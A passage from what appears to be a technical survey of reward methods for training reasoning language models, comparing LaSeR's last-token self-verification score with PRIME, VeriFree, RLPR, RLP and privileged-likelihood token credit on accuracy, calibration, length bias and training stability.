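| AIME 2024 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.5 | 76.0 | 75.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Average | 47.9 | 75.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 | 77.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter policy's last-token score grades the policy's own solutions slightly better than a 72-billion-parameter reward model does. But the score was trained on this policy's solutions, and the three Qwen reward models were not. The score also doesn't beat the 72-billion-parameter model on solutions from the other two policies. It averages 79.6 against the model's 80.0 for Qwen2.5-7B, and 72.5 against 77.9 for OctoThinker.

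The fairest comparison is with the reward model trained from the same backbone, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B. Yang and colleagues trained it on 500,000 solutions that the LaSeR policy wrote for the DeepMath problems. The LaSeR run used about as many labels (500 steps of 1,024 solutions each, or 512,000). Using the last-token score instead of this reward model removes the need for a second model but loses 1.3 points of accuracy on average, if the difference is real.

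The whole deficit comes from AIME 2024. Without that benchmark, the last-token score averages 80.8 and the explicit model 80.1. The low AIME 2024 result may be specific to the final checkpoint. After 200 steps, in a test that compared the constant reference value with the exact one, the score's F1 on AIME 2024 was 77.9. By the end of training it had dropped to 64.6, and it was also low (63.3) in the run that kept the score out of the reward. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a few can change the result considerably, but the drop still suggests that more training of the policy doesn't necessarily improve the score.

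### Ranking solutions to the same problem

Verification F1 pools solutions to many problems, so a grader can do well by estimating how hard each problem is. A grader that gave every solution the policy's average success rate on that problem would accept most correct solutions and reject most wrong ones, but it could not distinguish correct from wrong solutions to the same problem.

Computing AUROC separately within each problem excludes this shortcut. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from the Open-Reasoner-Zero policy and left out problems where all 32 were right or all were wrong. The last-token score had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The reward model did better on MATH-500 (0.77 against 0.72) and AMC 2023 (0.73 against 0.68), while the last-token score did better on the other three benchmarks, with the largest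 gap on AIME 2025 (0.74 against 0.60). They report no AUROC for the reward model on the same backbone.

An AUROC of 0.72 means that a wrong solution outranks a correct one in more than a quarter of the comparisons, a much weaker result than the F1 values would lead one to expect. Given the acceptance rates above, a correct solution to one MATH-500 problem would outrank a wrong solution to another in about 87% of cases, if pairs on the same side of the threshold split evenly. Some of the gap arises because the AUROC omits the problems that are easiest to judge. But much of the score's accuracy evidently comes from estimating how likely the policy is to solve each problem. Such an estimate helps a user decide whether to trust an answer, but is less useful for choosing between answers to the same problem.

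AIME 2024 shows the opposite pattern. It has the highest AUROC of the five benchmarks (0.77) but the lowest F1. Its F1 and overall accuracy imply that the policy accepted only about half of its correct solutions. The policy often scored correct solutions above wrong ones, but many of those scores were below the 0.5 threshold for acceptance. A lower threshold would have helped, but no one could know that without an answer key.

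### Calibration

The last-token score has an average expected calibration error of 0.090 over the five benchmarks, compared with 0.251 for the 72-billion-parameter reward model. Its error is below 0.08 on every benchmark except AMC 2023, where it is 0.162 and the reward model does slightly better. The class weights in LaSeR's loss move the score away from the plain probability of correctness, so low calibration error wasn't guaranteed.

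The comparison gives LaSeR an advantage, however, because Yang and colleagues fitted its score to labels of 0 and 1 on this policy's solutions, and the large model was not fitted to them. Developers can often repair poor calibration by fitting a simple curve from scores to probabilities on a few hundred labelled solutions. The curve leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the large model's AUROC would stay at 0.69, but its calibration error could fall sharply.

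### Weighted voting

Weighted voting returns the final answer with the highest total score, so it can overrule a mistaken majority. Suppose five of eight solutions agree on a wrong answer and three have the right one. If the wrong solutions average 0.4 and the right ones average 0.7, the totals are 2.0 and 2.1, and the right answer wins. If the right solutions average only 0.6, their total is 1.8 and the wrong answer still wins.

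Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of voting on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench with up to 32 solutions per problem. Weighting votes by the last-token score improved accuracy for all three policies.

Other confidence scores have done worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight solutions per problem. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for multiple testing. The weighted vote gave the same answer as the majority in 98.5% of cases, and in the remaining cases it was right only 56.3% of the time. Part of the reason is that weighting can help only when the majority answer is wrong and at least one solution is right, which is rare.

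Althoubi didn't test LaSeR, whose score has the advantage of being trained on the policy's own solutions. But his results are a reason to want error bars on Yang and colleagues' voting curves, which have none. He also found that, with the same weights, two wrong answers to a problem were more likely to match when the model wrote out its reasoning first. A score has to be more accurate to outvote a larger group of identical wrong answers.

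### Solutions by other models

A verifier may have to grade text that the policy didn't write. The LaSeR version of Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged an F1 of 77.5 when grading solutions by a GRPO-trained Qwen2.5-7B, nearly the same as on its own solutions. On solutions by a GRPO-trained OctoThinker, it averaged 69.2.

Open-Reasoner-Zero is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the two policies probably write in similar ways, which makes the first result less surprising. OctoThinker comes from the Llama family and is a better test of transfer. Its average of 69.2 seems to cover only the three benchmarks other than AIME. The grader averages 81.9 for its own solutions on those three, so the drop is closer to 13 points than to 8. Even so, 69.2 is far above the 51.0 that OctoThinker achieved when prompted to judge its own solutions. Yang and colleagues didn't test solutions written by people.

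### Length as bias or signal

Longer solutions tend to get lower last-token scores. Among solutions to the same problem, the rank correlation between score and length averages −0.42, ranging from −0.26 on MATH-500 to −0.58 on AIME 2024. Yang and colleagues see this as consistent with findings that shorter reasoning tends to be better. But they rejected the whole-answer score partly because of its length bias, and the last-token score may have a similar one.

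The score's formula doesn't sum over tokens, so the network must have learned any dependence on length. It may have done so because length helps predict whether a solution is correct. In *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, the median wrong solution was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the distributions overlapped considerably. Althoubi found that length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.965 on one benchmark.

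A perfect grader, which gives every correct solution a 1 and every wrong one a 0, could also produce a correlation of −0.42 between score and length. This happens if half of the solutions to a problem are correct and a correct solution is shorter than a wrong one in 74% of pairs. On AIME 2024, where only 19% of the solutions are correct, a perfect grader would reach −0.58 only if correct solutions were shorter in at least 93% of pairs. It is more likely that the score also falls with length among solutions that are equally wrong.

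Some of the signal may reflect the length limit rather than the quality of the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports an extreme case with a small model on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that a program could read were correct. Many of the solutions marked wrong had been cut off before they reached an answer. Yang and colleagues allow 8,192 tokens, which makes this less common, but a policy could still learn that very long solutions tend to end without an answer.

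So length is probably useful evidence about this policy's solutions, but it would bias the score on text where length means something else. For example, a careful student who writes out every step might get a low score for a correct proof. A simple first check would be the AUROC of length alone on the same 32 solutions per problem, which Yang and colleagues don't report. If choosing the shorter solution were right 72% of the time, the score would rank solutions no better than length alone.

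*U-Space* describes two stronger tests. One compares correct and wrong solutions of similar length. The other lengthens the reasoning without adding information and keeps the final answer fixed, so any systematic change in the score must come from the inserted tokens. Nobody seems to have applied either test to LaSeR.

### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states as input. The last-token score is nearly a linear function of the final hidden state, so a linear probe is the simplest alternative to it. The probe needs the same labels but can't damage the policy's reasoning, because it leaves the policy unchanged.

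In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model predicted correctness on AIME with an AUROC above 0.9, and a linear probe was enough for many of the models and datasets. The probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, and larger models gave better results. The AUROC is calculated over a whole test set, so it isn't comparable with LaSeR's 0.72, which is calculated within problems.

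Kirin reports tests across questions separately from tests that compare answers to the same question. On GSM8K, a probe on the hidden states before the final answer had an AUROC of 0.745 across questions. Three length features alone reached 0.687, and length combined with token probabilities reached 0.731. Adding the hidden states to these features raised the AUROC to 0.797, so the hidden states contained some information that the other features lacked. On a synthetic logic task, Kirin used a probe on only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning. Across questions, simple facts about the question combined with token probabilities did about as well as the probe. But when Kirin compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, in a test with only 73 pairs.

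These results suggest that some of the information LaSeR's score uses may be present in a model before any training on the score. Yang and colleagues don't compare their method with a probe on the GRPO-trained policy. That comparison would show how much of the accuracy comes from changing the network and how much from reading what it already contains. If the probe did equally well, a developer could train the policy as usual and fit the probe afterwards as a grader.

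### ReVISE and FABSVer

In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) also judge a solution by the model's prediction at the position after it, but their model acts on that judgment. It either writes the end token to accept its answer or writes a special "refine" token and tries again. They train the model to make this choice with DPO and ordinary next-token training, using pairs where the end token is preferred after a correct solution and "refine" after a wrong one. The probability of the end token then weights the answer in a vote.

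With five samples per problem, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 37.6% of MATH-500 using ReVISE, compared with 35.6% using the best other training method tested. This gain combines the effects of self-correction, weighted voting and a different training method, so it doesn't measure how accurate the verdicts are.

Yang and colleagues call ReVISE a special case of their framework, for the same reason they give for cross-entropy training. That argument concerns how probable the verdict should become. It doesn't show which method grades better, and they report no experiment comparing the two. The methods also serve different purposes. ReVISE needs its verdict tokens to be likely because a model can act only on a verdict it writes, whereas LaSeR is designed to keep its token so unlikely that the model never produces it.

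*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) returns to written verdicts but avoids the second prompt by having the model write its reasoning, answer and verdict in a single response. It reportedly takes 51 to 71% of the training time of earlier methods that generate verdicts separately. A correct answer in the right format earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is also correct and 0.5 if it is not. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the verdict marks it as wrong and 0 otherwise.

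This reward makes the verdicts lenient. If the model thinks its answer has probability $q$ of being correct, its expected reward is $q$ for claiming correctness and $0.5q + 0.25(1-q)$ for admitting an error. Claiming correctness therefore has the higher expected reward whenever $q$ is above one third. LaSeR's loss keeps grading separate from the reward for solving, at least until the score becomes part of that reward. It also gives a graded score instead of a yes or no.

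Yang and colleagues also propose repeating the chosen token several times after the solution and adding up its log-probabilities, which would give the network more computation before the final score. They leave this to future work. They have released their code and three trained models, but as of October 2026, no independent replication of LaSeR seems to have appeared.

### General reasoning

The score is much weaker outside mathematics. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on WebInstruct-verified, a set of questions on many subjects. Rules can't check many of the answers, so a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model supplied the labels. The resulting score had a within-problem AUROC of 0.61 on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, and 0.58 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Using the score in the reward made the policy worse, so they left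 it out.

They still report a benefit from weighted voting with four solutions per question. Weighted voting reached 67.1% on MMLU-Pro and 46.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 66.5% and 44.4% for majority voting by a policy trained with GRPO. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the difference is three questions. The two voting methods were also applied to different policies, so the score may not explain the difference.

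Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak score. The model may be worse at general reasoning than at mathematics, which would limit how well it can judge, or the small verifier may have supplied unreliable labels.

Their own results give some reason to doubt the first. The Open-Reasoner-Zero policy solved only 15 to 19% of the AIME problems and 83% of those in MATH-500, yet its AUROC was higher on AIME. A low success rate doesn't by itself prevent a model from ranking its solutions, though mathematical ability may differ from ability in other subjects in ways that success rates don't show.

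The second explanation works only for some kinds of error. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones at random. A solution with probability $q$ of being correct then has an expected label of $0.2 + 0.6q$. The scores move towards the middle, but their order stays the same, so with enough data the AUROC wouldn't change. Systematic errors are more harmful, because if the verifier tends to accept confident but wrong explanations, the policy will learn to give them high scores.

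The answer format may also contribute. Both tests are multiple-choice, so a solution with faulty reasoning can reach the right letter by luck, and no grader can recognise a lucky guess from the reasoning. Althoubi found that length predicts correctness much better for open-ended mathematics than for multiple-choice questions, and attributes the difference to the format. If LaSeR's score relies partly on length, it should also predict correctness less well on multiple-choice questions.

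Changing one factor at a time would separate these explanations. To test the verifier, one could train the same model on general questions with known answers, once with labels from the answer key and once with labels from the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. If the AUROC rose well above 0.6 with the answer-key labels, the verifier would be the cause. If it didn't, one could repeat the run with a stronger model and the answer-key labels. To test the format, one could turn mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and see whether the AUROC falls.

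## Training with probability rewards that use outside answers

The last-token score rates a solution without using the right answer, and it performed poorly on general questions. During training, however, the developer usually has the right answer to every problem. Several methods use that answer and compute the rest of the reward from log-probabilities.

### PRIME: a reward model that keeps learning

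A single reward for a complete solution doesn't show which tokens helped. Yuan and colleagues obtained step scores from a log-ratio trained on outcome labels, but they trained it once and used it only to select finished solutions. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use the same kind of score in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, gives each token the reward

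$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is a reward model separate from the policy. Yuan and colleagues found that training a model to grade made it much worse at solving problems, and keeping the two models separate avoids this. The policy, the reward model and the reference model start as identical copies.

In each step, the policy writes $K$ solutions to a problem (four in the main run), and a program grades them. In mathematics, the outcome reward $r_o$ is the usual 1 or 0, and in programming it is the share of tests that the code passes. These outcomes are the only information about correctness from outside, and PRIME uses them twice. They are the labels for a cross-entropy update of the reward model, and they also enter the policy's advantage directly:

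$$A_t^i = \sum_{s \ge t} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[r_\phi(y_s^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j)\Big] + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j)$$

The first part subtracts the other solutions' average token reward $\bar r_\phi$ from each token reward, then adds up the results from position $t$ onwards with a discount factor γ. The second part compares the solution's outcome with those of the other solutions. If one solution out of four is correct, this part is 1 for that solution and −1/3 for each of the others.

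Updating the reward model matters because a fixed one is accurate only on text like its training data. If the policy found that restating the problem raised its token rewards without improving its answers, a fixed reward model would keep rewarding the habit. In PRIME, the next batches contain wrong solutions with the same habit, and training on their labels lowers those solutions' log-ratios. PRIME's data change with the policy, whereas DPO had a coverage problem because its data stayed fixed. The update needs no extra labels, since the policy's own training already requires the outcomes. Updating a reward model that learns from step labels would take about ten times as many samples. However, an outcome label corrects only the total reward for a solution, so how the reward divides among the tokens still depends on how the reward model generalises.

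Cui and colleagues call the online updating key to PRIME's success. They also report that initializing the reward model as a copy of the policy's starting model worked better than using a reward model trained beforehand, which suggests that fresh data matter more than prior reward training.

Cui and colleagues mainly compare PRIME with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which uses only the outcome part of the advantage. Both runs began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B after fine-tuning on 230,000 worked solutions. PRIME reached the same training reward as RLOO in 2.5 times fewer steps and ended with a training reward 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, up from 28.8% before reinforcement learning. Cui and colleagues report an average of 36.9% for RLOO, but their seven listed results average 38.1%, so PRIME's lead is about 2.9 points instead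 of 4.1. Scores also vary a good deal between checkpoints, and PRIME averaged only 36.5% at step 160. Because the RLOO run has no token rewards, the comparison measures the combined effect of using token rewards and updating them.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a competing method, PURE, based on the premise that adding up future token rewards amplifies errors in the step rewards and lets a policy exploit steps that score too high. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) regards PRIME as a practical way to turn outcome labels into frequent feedback, but cites the sensitivity to wording that Razin and colleagues found as a reason to make such rewards more faithful.

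The outcome label can be a graded score instead of a yes or no. *AgentRM* (2025) trains a log-ratio reward model for agents with a squared-error loss, using the progress rate that the task environment reports for 16 attempts at each task.

### VeriFree: the probability of the known answer

PRIME still needs a program that can check whether two answers match. In law, biology or economics, such programs often reject correct answers that are worded differently. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this comparison. Its method, VeriFree, lets the policy write its reasoning, replaces the policy's final answer with the known one and uses the probability of the known answer as the reward.

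To see why this works, split a response into its reasoning $z$ and its final answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the known answer. If $a^*$ is the only string that counts as correct, the reward is 1 when $a = a^*$ and 0 otherwise. For given reasoning, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]\big] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^*] = \pi(a^* \mid x,z)$$

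because every term in the sum except the one for $a^*$ is zero. Averaging both sides over the reasoning gives the policy's success rate, so VeriFree and an exact-match checker have the same objective. The formula doesn't use a log-ratio, a reference model or a KL penalty, and it holds for any policy.

The probability is also a less noisy signal. Suppose some reasoning leads to the known answer 30% of the time. A checker that grades one sampled answer returns 1 or 0, with an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that replacing a sampled answer with the exact average never increases the variance of the training update.

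The update itself has two parts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

The first gradient makes useful reasoning more likely, and the second trains the policy to give the known answer after that reasoning. Both are weighted by the known answer's probability. Two earlier methods, JLB and LaTRO, train the known answer at full weight after any reasoning. If the known answer is six, they push the policy to write "6" even after reasoning that ends with seven apples. Their reward also uses the logarithm of the probability, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these differences explain why the earlier methods did worse than training with a checker.

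Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that checks the policy's answer against the known one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, verifier | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, before | SuperGPQA, verifier | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
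|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matches or slightly outperforms the verifier, without a second model in memory. The verifier run also penalised wrong formats and answers of unusual length, so answer matching is not the only difference between the rewards. The experiment also favours VeriFree because Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose known answer has fewer than seven tokens, and short answers have fewer alternative wordings.

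They also report a correlation of 0.82 between the average probability of the known answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro over the course of training. Both rise as the policy improves, so the correlation doesn't measure how well the probability separates good reasoning from bad on a single question.

### How the reward undervalues other wordings

The derivation fails when several strings are correct. Suppose the known answer is "8/5", which equals 1.6, and consider two invented pieces of reasoning:

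| Reasoning | Probability of "8/5" | Probability of "1.6" | Probability of a wrong answer | Chance of being correct | VeriFree reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Reasoning A is almost always right, but it gets one eighth of the reward of reasoning B, which is right half the time, so training would favour B. Training would also teach the policy to write fractions. This would shrink the problem if the policy could predict the form of the known answer from the question, but it can't learn which form to use if the dataset mixes fractions and decimals without a pattern.

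Gupta and Joshi describe this as a trade in which VeriFree avoids accepting the wrong answers that a verifier model accepts, but misses the correct answers that exact matching rejects. The obvious correction is to add up the probabilities of all equivalent answers. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a mathematics dataset and found a slight benefit. They sampled answers from a stronger model and used a rule-based checker to collect the equivalent ones. The result may mean that one answer string is usually enough in mathematics, but it is little evidence about subjects where answers are sentences. The correction also requires a matching rule, which VeriFree was supposed to remove.

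A fixed list of equivalents wouldn't always be right either. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π can depend on the question and on how exact the answer must be.

### RLPR: averaging over the answer's tokens

Long answers cause a second difficulty, because one improbable word can make the probability of the whole answer tiny. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, replace the product of the token probabilities with their average:

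$$r = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a^*|} \pi(a^*_i \mid x, z, a^*_{<i}), \qquad \hat r = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, r - r')\big)$$

Here $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens in the known answer, and $r'$ is the same average when the policy gives the answer without reasoning. Subtracting $r'$ removes credit for answers that are easy to guess.

In Yu and colleagues' example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The first token might be improbable in both cases because it has a common synonym. The products of the probabilities are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the averages are 0.537 and 0.550.

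But the average token probability is no longer the chance of being correct, and it can stay high despite a decisive mistake. Suppose the known answer has five tokens, including a crucial "not". If sound reasoning gives every token a probability of 0.95, the average is 0.95. If unsound reasoning points to the opposite conclusion, "not" might have a probability of 0.02 while the other four tokens stay at 0.95, because the model predicts each token after reading the earlier tokens of the known answer. The average then falls only to 0.76, while the product falls from 0.77 to 0.016. Training compares responses to the same question, so a gap of 0.19 can be enough, but noise can obscure it more easily than the larger gap between the products.

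Because $r'$ is the same for every response to a question, subtracting it has no effect by itself if the algorithm also subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does. Only the lower limit of zero then makes a difference, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the known answer less likely. Removing both the subtraction and the limits lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and by 2.4 points on Minerva, a set of mathematics problems.

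Yu and colleagues tested the reward against human judgments. They sampled eight responses to each question, had people judge them, and kept 50 mathematics and 50 general questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They computed each method's AUROC among the responses to each question. A rule-based checker reached 0.95 on mathematics but only 0.61 on general questions, about what we would expect if it accepted 22% of the correct responses and no wrong ones. A trained verifier model reached 0.92 on mathematics and 0.69 on general questions. The average token probability did slightly better than the verifier model on mathematics and much better on general questions, where it reached about 0.90.

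LaSeR's last-token score had an AUROC of about 0.6 on general questions, also measured within questions. The models and questions differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the known answer is the most likely reason for most of the gap. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, which could hardly solve many of these problems by itself, gave better rewards than the trained verifier. It was given the answer and only had to assess whether the reasoning led to it. The reward also had almost no correlation with length (−0.06, compared with −0.42 for LaSeR in mathematics), which makes sense if the known answer is better evidence than length.

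Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The table gives average accuracy in percent on seven benchmarks, three of them in mathematics.

| Starting model | Before | Rule-based checker | 1.5B verifier model | VeriFree | RLPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 19.9 | 25.3 | – | – | 26.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.6 | 38.5 | – | – | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 53.6 |

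RLPR leads in every comparison, but on Gemma and Qwen it beats the rule-based checker by only about a point. Averaging the token probabilities was essential on this data. When Yu and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer instead, accuracy on TheoremQA was 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. VeriFree avoids such a drop by leaving out long answers, but this discards many questions.

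Yu and colleagues produced the VeriFree result in the table by running the method on a model that Zhou and colleagues had not trained. VeriFree scored 2.6 points lower than training with a verifier model in that run, but matched it in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and Joshi note that the same method gets different results in papers that use different graders for the final tests. Rules made too many mistakes outside multiple-choice questions, so Yu and colleagues used two language models as verifiers to grade the final tests, even though VeriFree needs no verifier for training.

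On mathematics data, where a reliable checker exists, adding the probability reward to the checker's reward raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered it on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%. The case for RLPR is therefore strongest where answers take many forms.

### RLP: ordinary text as the answer

Question-answer pairs are scarce compared with ordinary text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, treat the next token of a real document as the known answer. The model writes a short thought $c$ before predicting the token $x_t$, and the thought earns

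$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\bar p$ is a slowly updated average of the model's earlier versions, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Averaged over real text, the reward equals the reduction in next-token prediction loss.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP training, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training on the same text and 30.3% before either kind of training. After both versions received identical further training on worked solutions and checked answers, the RLP version still scored higher, at 42.5% compared with 39.9%. For a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. These gains show that training with this reward can produce useful reasoning. But the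 reward is higher for thoughts that help predict what an author wrote, whether or not the author was right, so it has the same limit as the endogenous reward.

### When a likelihood difference can serve as token credit

Another group of methods looks for token rewards without training a reward model. The policy writes a solution, and then a copy of the same model reads the problem together with a hint, such as the known solution or a critique. The copy doesn't write anything; the method only records the probability it gives to each token $v$ of the policy's solution at state $s$:

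$$d(s,v) = \log q(v \mid s, \text{hint}) - \log \pi(v \mid s)$$

Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, call this a privileged-likelihood score, because the hint is available only during training. They object that the score measures how the hint changes a prediction, whereas token credit should measure how a token changes the chance of success. In their example, a correct solution of 2z + 3 = 11 gets a negative total score, partly because the hint makes an opening such as "Let's think step by step" less likely.

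Let $Q(s,v)$ be the expected outcome if the policy chooses token $v$ and then continues as usual. Nguyen and colleagues prove that $d$ values every small shift in the next-token probabilities in proportion to $Q$ only if

$$d(s,v) = \omega_0(s) + \omega_1(s)\,Q(s,v), \qquad \omega_1(s) > 0$$

In other words, the score must equal the action value times a positive scale, plus an offset, where the scale and offset may depend on the state but not on the token. Ranking the tokens correctly isn't enough. Suppose three tokens have action values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4. Moving 0.2 of probability from the middle token to the other two, 0.1 to each, leaves the expected outcome unchanged but raises the expected score by 0.2, so training on the score would still make the change.

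The token log-ratio of an exactly optimal policy has the required form with the soft action value in place of $Q$, because it equals that value minus the state's value, divided by β. A model that has merely read a hint gives no such guarantee. Comparing a helpful hint with a misleading one comes closer. If the two hints made the copy predict exactly as in successful and in failed solutions, Bayes' rule would make the difference in log-probabilities equal to

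$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s,v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

where logit $p$ is $\log(p/(1-p))$. This puts the tokens in the right order but still distorts the gaps. Success rates of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the last gain of 0.09 would count for slightly more than the first gain of 0.4. And two written hints can differ in length, format or the numbers they reveal, which has nothing to do with success.

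Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose three checks before training on such a score: whether it separates correct solutions from wrong ones, whether the hint's writer had read the solution being scored, and what the training loss does to the score. They applied these checks to gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. A language model that saw the known solution wrote one helpful and one misleading hint for each attempt.

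Averaged over a solution's tokens, the score failed to separate correct solutions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.505, or 0.474 after adjusting for length. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the token scores must be wrong as well. This follows if the scale is the same in every state, because the centred scores would then add up to the outcome minus the starting value, which is never negative for a correct solution and never positive for a wrong one. If the scale varied between states, useful token scores could in principle give a poor average, so the result is strong evidence but not quite proof. An external judge with the same inputs picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the inputs did contain the information needed to tell solutions apart.

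A hint written about one solution may simply match that solution's wording. In a test of this, such hints gave an AUROC of 0.588. Hints written about a different solution to the same problem gave 0.512 in one version and 0.416 in another, so removing the hint's dependence on the solution did not uncover a signal that the dependence had masked.

The loss made matters worse by concentrating the updates on the tokens where the policy was most uncertain. The most uncertain tenth of tokens accounted for between 57% and 71% of the total size of the token advantages. Nguyen and colleagues then added the score to a checker's outcome reward in five ways, with various limits and penalties, but the checker didn't keep the bad token score from harming the policy. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for the outcome reward alone. Every confidence interval for the difference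 excluded zero, even with only 30 problems.

The same kind of score worked in biology, with Qwen3-8B as the model and only the correct answer as the hint. Without a thinking phase, the AUROC was 0.924 and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose from 31.5% to 58.3%. With a thinking phase, the AUROC was 0.813 and accuracy rose from 26.3% to 54.3%. The high AUROC may come largely from the last few tokens, because a copy of the model that has read the correct answer will assign a higher probability to any solution that states it. The score would then work like a rule that checks whether the final answer matches, and these results wouldn't show that it credits the right steps.

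### Which part of the verifier each method replaces

| Method | What still comes from outside | What log-probabilities replace |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Answer key or tests, and a matching rule | Step labels |
| VeriFree and RLPR | Answer key | Matching rule |
| RLP | Real text | Matching rule, with the next token as the answer key |
| Privileged likelihood | Known answer or solution, sometimes with a written critique and a checker | Step labels, if the score passes the checks |

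All of these methods still need a source of correct answers. If a developer has an answer key but no reliable way to compare answers with it, VeriFree suits short answers and RLPR suits longer ones. PRIME suits a developer who has a good checker and wants more detailed feedback from it.

The distinction matters most after training, when a user asks a question with no known answer. VeriFree, RLPR and the biology score can't be computed then. PRIME's reward model can still score a solution, but its accuracy depends on how well its log-ratios generalise to the new question.

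## Training with the model's own score in place of a verifier

VeriFree and RLPR need the right answer to every training problem. A developer without those answers could reward the policy with its own score instead. Training would then make high-scoring answers more common, and the score would have to stay accurate on those answers in particular, which is harder than grading a fixed set of solutions.

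### LaSeR without the checker's reward

LaSeR normally uses the last-token score only as a small addition to the answer checker's reward. Yang and colleagues also tried the score as the only reward, switching to it after training Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with LaSeR for 200 steps. The checker still labelled every solution, so the squared-error loss kept correcting the score. Training collapsed after about 60 more steps. They conclude that the score should only supplement the checker's reward, but they report a single run and don't analyse the cause.

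A feedback loop is a plausible explanation. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and the trained score ranks a wrong solution above a correct one in more than a quarter of these comparisons. Each time this happens, training makes the wrong solution more likely, so the next batch contains more solutions of the kind the score overrates. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can turn slight score differences among eight wrong solutions into large advantages, whereas the checker would give all eight the same reward.

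The checker's labels counteract this loop, but only after the policy has written the overrated solutions. The policy and the score also share a network, so any change in how the policy writes can change how solutions are scored. PRIME trains its reward model on similar labels, but it also uses the checked outcome to penalise overrated solutions directly.

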